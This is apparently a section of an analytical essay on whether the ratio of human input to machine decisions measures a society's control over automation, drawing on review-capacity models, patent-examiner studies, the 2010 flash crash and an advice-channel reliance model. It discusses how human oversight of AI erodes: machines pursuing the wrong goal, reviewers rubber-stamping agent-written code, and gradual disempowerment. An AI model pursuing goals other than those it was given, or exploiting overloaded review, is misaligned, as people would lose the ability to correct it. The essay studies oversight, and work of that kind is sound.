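Layered control works only if the fast layer pursues the goal it was given. Ashby assumes this in his diagram, where the controller is someone "whom R must obey" and R is the regulator. Suppose a faulty thermostat holds a room at 25°C when its owner has set it to 20°C. The better it regulates the temperature, the more reliably the room is too warm. If the owner opens a window, the thermostat turns up the heating, as it would for any other disturbance that cooled the room. A more capable fast layer therefore increases a person's control only if it has the right goal, and otherwise reduces that control.

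A gap between the goal a person wants and the one a machine pursues is itself a deviation. If the gap doubles every month, closing it takes more than 1 bit of information about it a month, even if the machine handles every other disturbance perfectly. People have to get that information by checking what the machine does, and they can check only a small share of a fast machine's decisions.

### Why the theorems do not fit a whole society

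Nair and colleagues assume that the sender and the controller both know the equations that govern the system. Conant and Ashby argue that a brain must learn by forming a model of its environment to regulate successfully, but nobody has a reliable set of equations for a society. Without them, even the required rate is uncertain, because a deviation needs 48 bits over a four-year term if it doubles every month but only 24 if it doubles every two months.

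The theorem also measures deviations from one agreed target. If half a town wants higher taxes and the other half wants lower ones, each side will treat the other's correction as a new disturbance. Ashby assigns such cases, where several regulators pursue different goals in the same system, to game theory. With more feedback, the town council would learn more about the disagreement, but this would not settle which target to use.

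Societies are not linear either. A rumour spreads more slowly once most people have heard it, and a bank run can speed up as more customers notice the queue. Nair and colleagues extend the theorem to nonlinear systems, but their minimum rate depends on how the system behaves near its target, and the controller must first be able to bring it there. A country in crisis may be far from any such point. The law of requisite variety and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem do not require linearity, but getting a number from either would require a list of the states a country could be in or the disturbances it could face. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem would also require their probabilities.

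## Does the ratio of human input to machine decisions track loss of control?

The control-bandwidth ratio can be calculated from just two totals, without equations describing a society or a list of its possible states. The earlier estimates for the United States give several versions of the ratio.

| Human input in one year | Bits | Bits per ad broadcast | Bits per final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
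| General elections | 6 × 10⁸ | 0.000006 | 0.000015 |
| Purchases | 2 × 10¹² | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Everything people do while awake | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 650 | 1,750 |

The third column divides human input by the 107 trillion broadcasts of Americans' data in ad auctions, and the fourth divides it by the roughly 40 trillion ads, feed items and share trades that programs select. If only ballots count as input, the ratio in the third column is about 6 bits per million decisions. Counting all waking activity raises it to about 650 bits per decision.

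### A gap of eight orders of magnitude

These two figures describe the same country in the same year, and one is more than 100 million times the other. The ratio can suggest that machines have taken over if human input is counted as ballots, or that people are firmly in charge if it is counted as waking activity. Neither total is a good measure of human input to these systems. Ballots leave out purchases, complaints and everything else people do to get what they want, while waking activity includes unrelated activities such as copying manuscripts and playing Tetris.

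A ratio calculated the same way every year could still show a trend, but the trend would mostly reflect the number of machine decisions. The information in ballots hardly changes from one election to the next. If broadcasts grew by 28% a year, as PubMatic's impressions did in 2025, the ballot version of the ratio would fall by 22% a year, even if elections affected the government exactly as much as before. Such growth would take about 75 years to change the ratio as much as measuring human input by ballots instead of waking activity does.

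### Comparing review with what needs review

It is unclear whether anyone has published this ratio for a whole society. Three works come close, though none of them calculates it.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) studies software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change. It compares G, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to verify a change properly, so H is 16 changes per eight-hour day. If the agents submit 160 changes a day, G is 160 and the reviewer has three minutes for each.

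Romanchuk and Bondar argue that above some multiple of H, reviewers stop judging the changes and approve whatever has passed the tests. The reviewer then has the authority to decide without the capacity to understand the decision. They call this a responsibility vacuum, and expect more automated tests to make it worse, because a reviewer who is short of time will look at the test results instead of the code. They don't measure where the threshold lies, and say their argument requires only that one exists.

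Some decisions take longer to review than others. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, allows for this with the condition

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items submitted, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. The coverage ratio, C ÷ (V × L), is the share of the necessary review that reviewers have time for.

Reviewing each of America's 4 × 10¹³ final selections for one minute would take about 670 billion hours a year. If all 240 million eligible voters each spent 2,000 hours a year reviewing, they would supply 480 billion hours, a coverage ratio of 0.72. But few people would want someone to review every post in a feed. If one selection in a million needed half an hour of review, 10,000 full-time reviewers could handle all of them. The amount of review required therefore depends much more on which decisions need it than on how many there are.

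Naito is mainly concerned with growth. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press attributed the surge to AI drafting. If the reviewing load grows at a rate g while capacity stays the same, the time until the load exceeds capacity is

t = ln(C ÷ today's load) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If its workload grew 30% a year, an office with twice the capacity it needs would reach its limit after 2.6 years, and each further doubling of its staff would add only another 2.6 years. Naito instead proposes capping the load that enters review and estimating that load from features a clerk can count, such as pages and patent claims. In a simulation with assumed inputs, this gave a median of three more years than strengthening review alone. Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

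Much depends on whether software can speed up reviewing as much as submitting. Naito doubts it, because somebody must still verify the software that does the checking. But people can verify a checker by sampling its verdicts, which weakens this objection. A sample of 400 gives the checker's error rate to within about 5 percentage points, however many verdicts it has issued. Sampling would probably miss a rare but disastrous error, though, and Naito's argument concerns fields where such errors matter most.

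The proposed remedies also conflict. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making one person responsible for the results of a batch of decisions, as an alternative to slowing the agents down or openly letting them decide. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) proposes banning batch approval and limiting how many cases a person can handle in a day.

### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider how people could lose control of a society without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. To detect such a change, they propose indicators including:

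- **Economy:** AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

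Counting only major decisions, or counting money, partly reflects what is at stake, which a count of bits does not. According to the argument about work, people can also have influence without sending any message, because an employer who needs workers has to treat them well enough that they stay, even if none complains.

Some of the indicators would be hard to interpret. Legislatures passed incomprehensible tax laws long before AI could draft them, and AI-made content may spread because people enjoy it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to learn how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

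### What happens when reviewers have less time

The review-capacity models assume that people judge less well when they are rushed. The US Patent Office provides a good test, because it gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracks about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cut an examiner's time by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time per application fell from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors assigned applications within a field roughly at random, so senior examiners did not get more deserving inventions.

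As examiners' time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average rate was 68%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to justify. The law requires an examiner who cannot give a reason for rejection to grant the patent, so time pressure pushes mistakes toward granting.

Frakes and Wasserman tested other explanations. Grant rates eventually fell while an examiner stayed at one grade and jumped at the next promotion, whereas growing leniency with experience should have raised them steadily. The last two promotions also let examiners approve more of their own work, but grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, when supervision stayed the same. After promotions, a smaller share of the inventions patented in the United States also won patents in Europe and Japan, which suggests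 the additional patents were weaker.

A later study of drug patents strengthens the case that time was the cause. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) looked at patents on secondary features of a drug, such as whether patients swallow it or apply it to the skin. After examiners were promoted, the share of their secondary patents that European examiners also approved fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such drop for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check. When the office gave all examiners two extra hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents improved.

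These results describe averages. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) notes that only one examiner decides each application, so nobody can observe what another examiner would have decided.

The control-bandwidth ratio would not have shown this decline, because a decision to grant or reject a patent carries at most one bit, whether it took 45 hours or 23. The coverage ratio would have fallen by about half if the original allowance was the time a proper review needed. The results also give little support to the sudden threshold that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, since grant rates rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points at each promotion. A collapse might still occur under much greater pressure, such as a tenfold overload.

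Reviewers also need more than time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists the power to intervene, relevant information, freedom to disagree and suitable intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers could override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

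### Where the ratio and control come apart

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which sets policy or examines results afterwards. Its example of control without a person watching is a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for human oversight but stays within limits engineers set in advance.

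A four-cylinder engine turning 3,000 times a minute typically injects fuel 100 times a second. A driver acting at 10 bits a second therefore supplies 0.1 bits per injection. If the engine speed doubles, the ratio halves, though the driver is no less in charge. Control is also layered when an autopilot holds an altitude. The pilot chooses the altitude with a few bits, and the machine makes thousands of small corrections.

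Preset limits work for fuel pumps because engineers understand the pump and can work out when the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood warn that this becomes impossible when the context changes or a system's range of actions is open-ended, so the pump example gives little reason to think preset limits would work for a general-purpose AI agent.

A low ratio can accompany good or bad control, even in an aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that automatically adjusted the stabilizer on its tail. According to EDPS, this software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little information and training struggled to override it. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The number of bits per correction would not distinguish this system from an autopilot that pilots can safely switch off.

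The ratio can also stay almost constant when people give up control of a very important decision. Suppose the United States let a program decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. This would add at most a few decisions to a total of about 40 trillion a year. If people also scrolled through their feeds 1% less that year, the ratio would rise, which would look like a gain in human control.

### The flash crash as a test

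On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, another share index, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

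The fund's instruction took little account of how other programs would react. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders passed 27,000 contracts around in 15 seconds but bought only about 200 net. Under the fund's rule, that volume required selling roughly 2,400 more contracts. Much of the volume came from programs reselling to one another, so it did not mean there were plenty of buyers, as high volume usually does.

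At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Selling then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not start because the program had stopped, though this sequence doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a wider safeguard. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that exchanges would have to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. At 10 bits a second, a person can handle 3,000 bits during a five-minute halt, compared with about 50 during a five-second pause, which is enough to notice trouble but hardly enough to find its cause.

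The ratio of human input to automated trading decisions was probably about as low on 5 May as on 6 May, so it would not have predicted which day the market would fail. The new rule for halting trading would not have raised the ratio either, because the rule contains only a few bits, a negligible amount beside the trillions of events that American markets record each year. But the halts stopped prices from moving, which gave people time to intervene. That time matters because the information needed for control depends on how fast errors grow.

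Romanchuk and Bondar cite high-frequency trading as an earlier case in which automation outgrew human oversight and regulators added controls only after a failure. Someone who saw the ratio falling might have asked sooner who could stop the market and how quickly, but would have needed other information to find the answer.

### Detecting review that exists only on paper

The ratio is most useful when a law or an organization says that a person reviews every decision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. Comparing reviewers' capacity with the number of decisions can reveal this problem before it causes an accident.

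In some cases, the limits of human throughput can be used to prove that proper review did not happen. Suppose a caseworker signs off 400 files in an eight-hour day, and each file is 2,000 words long, or about 10,000 bits at one bit per character. At Zheng and Meister's highest estimate of 45 bits a second, reading a file takes 3.7 minutes, but the caseworker has only 72 seconds. That is enough time to read at most about a third of each file, so the caseworker cannot have fully examined all of them.

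This test doesn't require Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold, and an outsider can apply it using only a count of approvals, the reviewers' hours and the length of a typical file. It can reveal inadequate review but can't confirm adequate review, because a caseworker with ten minutes per file may still approve everything unread, as the Robodebt staff might have done with more time. The test also applies only to decisions that need individual review, so failing it isn't evidence of lost control over a fuel pump or a feed whose users can change its settings.

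### Measures closer to control

Other measures show more directly whether people can change what machines do. Suppose an office receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. Staff decide the 5,000 largest, a program decides the rest, and staff review some of the program's decisions.

| Measure | Result for the office | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions weighted by stakes | Staff decide 5% of claims but 40% of the money | A small payment may matter more to a poor family than a large one to a richer family |
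| Override rate | Staff reverse 2% of the decisions they review | A low rate fits both an accurate program and inattentive staff |
| Seeded-error detection | Staff catch 50 of 200 errors that a manager planted | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time to halt | Stopping the program takes three days, or about 800 claims | The delay before anyone notices a fault may be much longer |
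| Shift in outcomes | Spending moves a fifth as far as the council wanted | Something else may have changed at the same time |

Weighting decisions by their stakes would fix the problem in the nuclear example, where one decision matters more than trillions of others. But people would have to agree on what counts as a stake, as they must for any calculation of the value of information. Money is easy to count, but measuring stakes in money would give a refused loan less weight than a routine share trade for a larger amount.

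Override rates are easy to collect but are weak evidence on their own. EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals received hiring and lending recommendations from either a fair program or a biased one, and were no more likely to follow the fair one. People may therefore overrule a machine often without correcting its worst mistakes. Reversals on appeal are better evidence of error, but they cover only people who knew they could appeal and had the means to do so.

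Planting errors makes override rates more informative. The staff in the example catch 25% of planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to spot, and staff are right whenever they reverse a decision, the 2% of decisions they reverse are a quarter of all the errors. The program is then wrong in about 8% of decisions, and 6% are still wrong after review. In a similar 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy declined significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

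Catching an error is useful only if somebody then fixes it, so a test of oversight should follow each error until it is corrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Since all of these runs failed, they don't show how often agents repair the problems they notice.

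The time needed to halt a system is informative only when compared with how fast harm grows. A ten-minute delay is far too long if losses double every minute but hardly matters if they grow by 5% a year. Organizations can measure the time to halt by running drills, as they do for fires, and counting the time staff take to notice the fault and find someone with the authority to act.

The shift in outcomes comes closest to what people mean by control:

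responsiveness = change in the outcome ÷ change that people wanted

Suppose the council wants to raise the share of money going to families with children from 40% to 50%, and a year later the share is 42%. Responsiveness is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If it had been 0.8 before the office introduced the program, the drop would be much better evidence of lost control than any change in the number of decisions. The measure also counts influence on officials who anticipate what the council wants and change course before receiving a message.

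It is difficult to separate people's influence from everything else that changed, but experiments can help. A researcher could open 1,000 accounts on a social network, press "show less politics" on a random half of them and compare the feeds. To study a national government, researchers would have to rely on natural experiments such as very close elections, because they can't assign voters' wishes at random.

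High responsiveness can still hide a loss of control if machines shape what people ask for. Suppose most residents of a town vote as the same AI assistant advises, and the council carries out the result exactly. Responsiveness is 1, yet whoever controls the assistant could decide the election. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser's messages. It changes after each round of advice:

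next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts fully independent follows the adviser 60% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually 83% of the time. The person might still cast the same number of votes and buy the same number of things, so a count of bits would show no change.

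Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can still guarantee, whatever an adviser says. A driver who uses navigation software every day but could find the way home without it has kept more power than one who could not. The model assumes that people's goals stay the same, so it doesn't cover an adviser that changes them.
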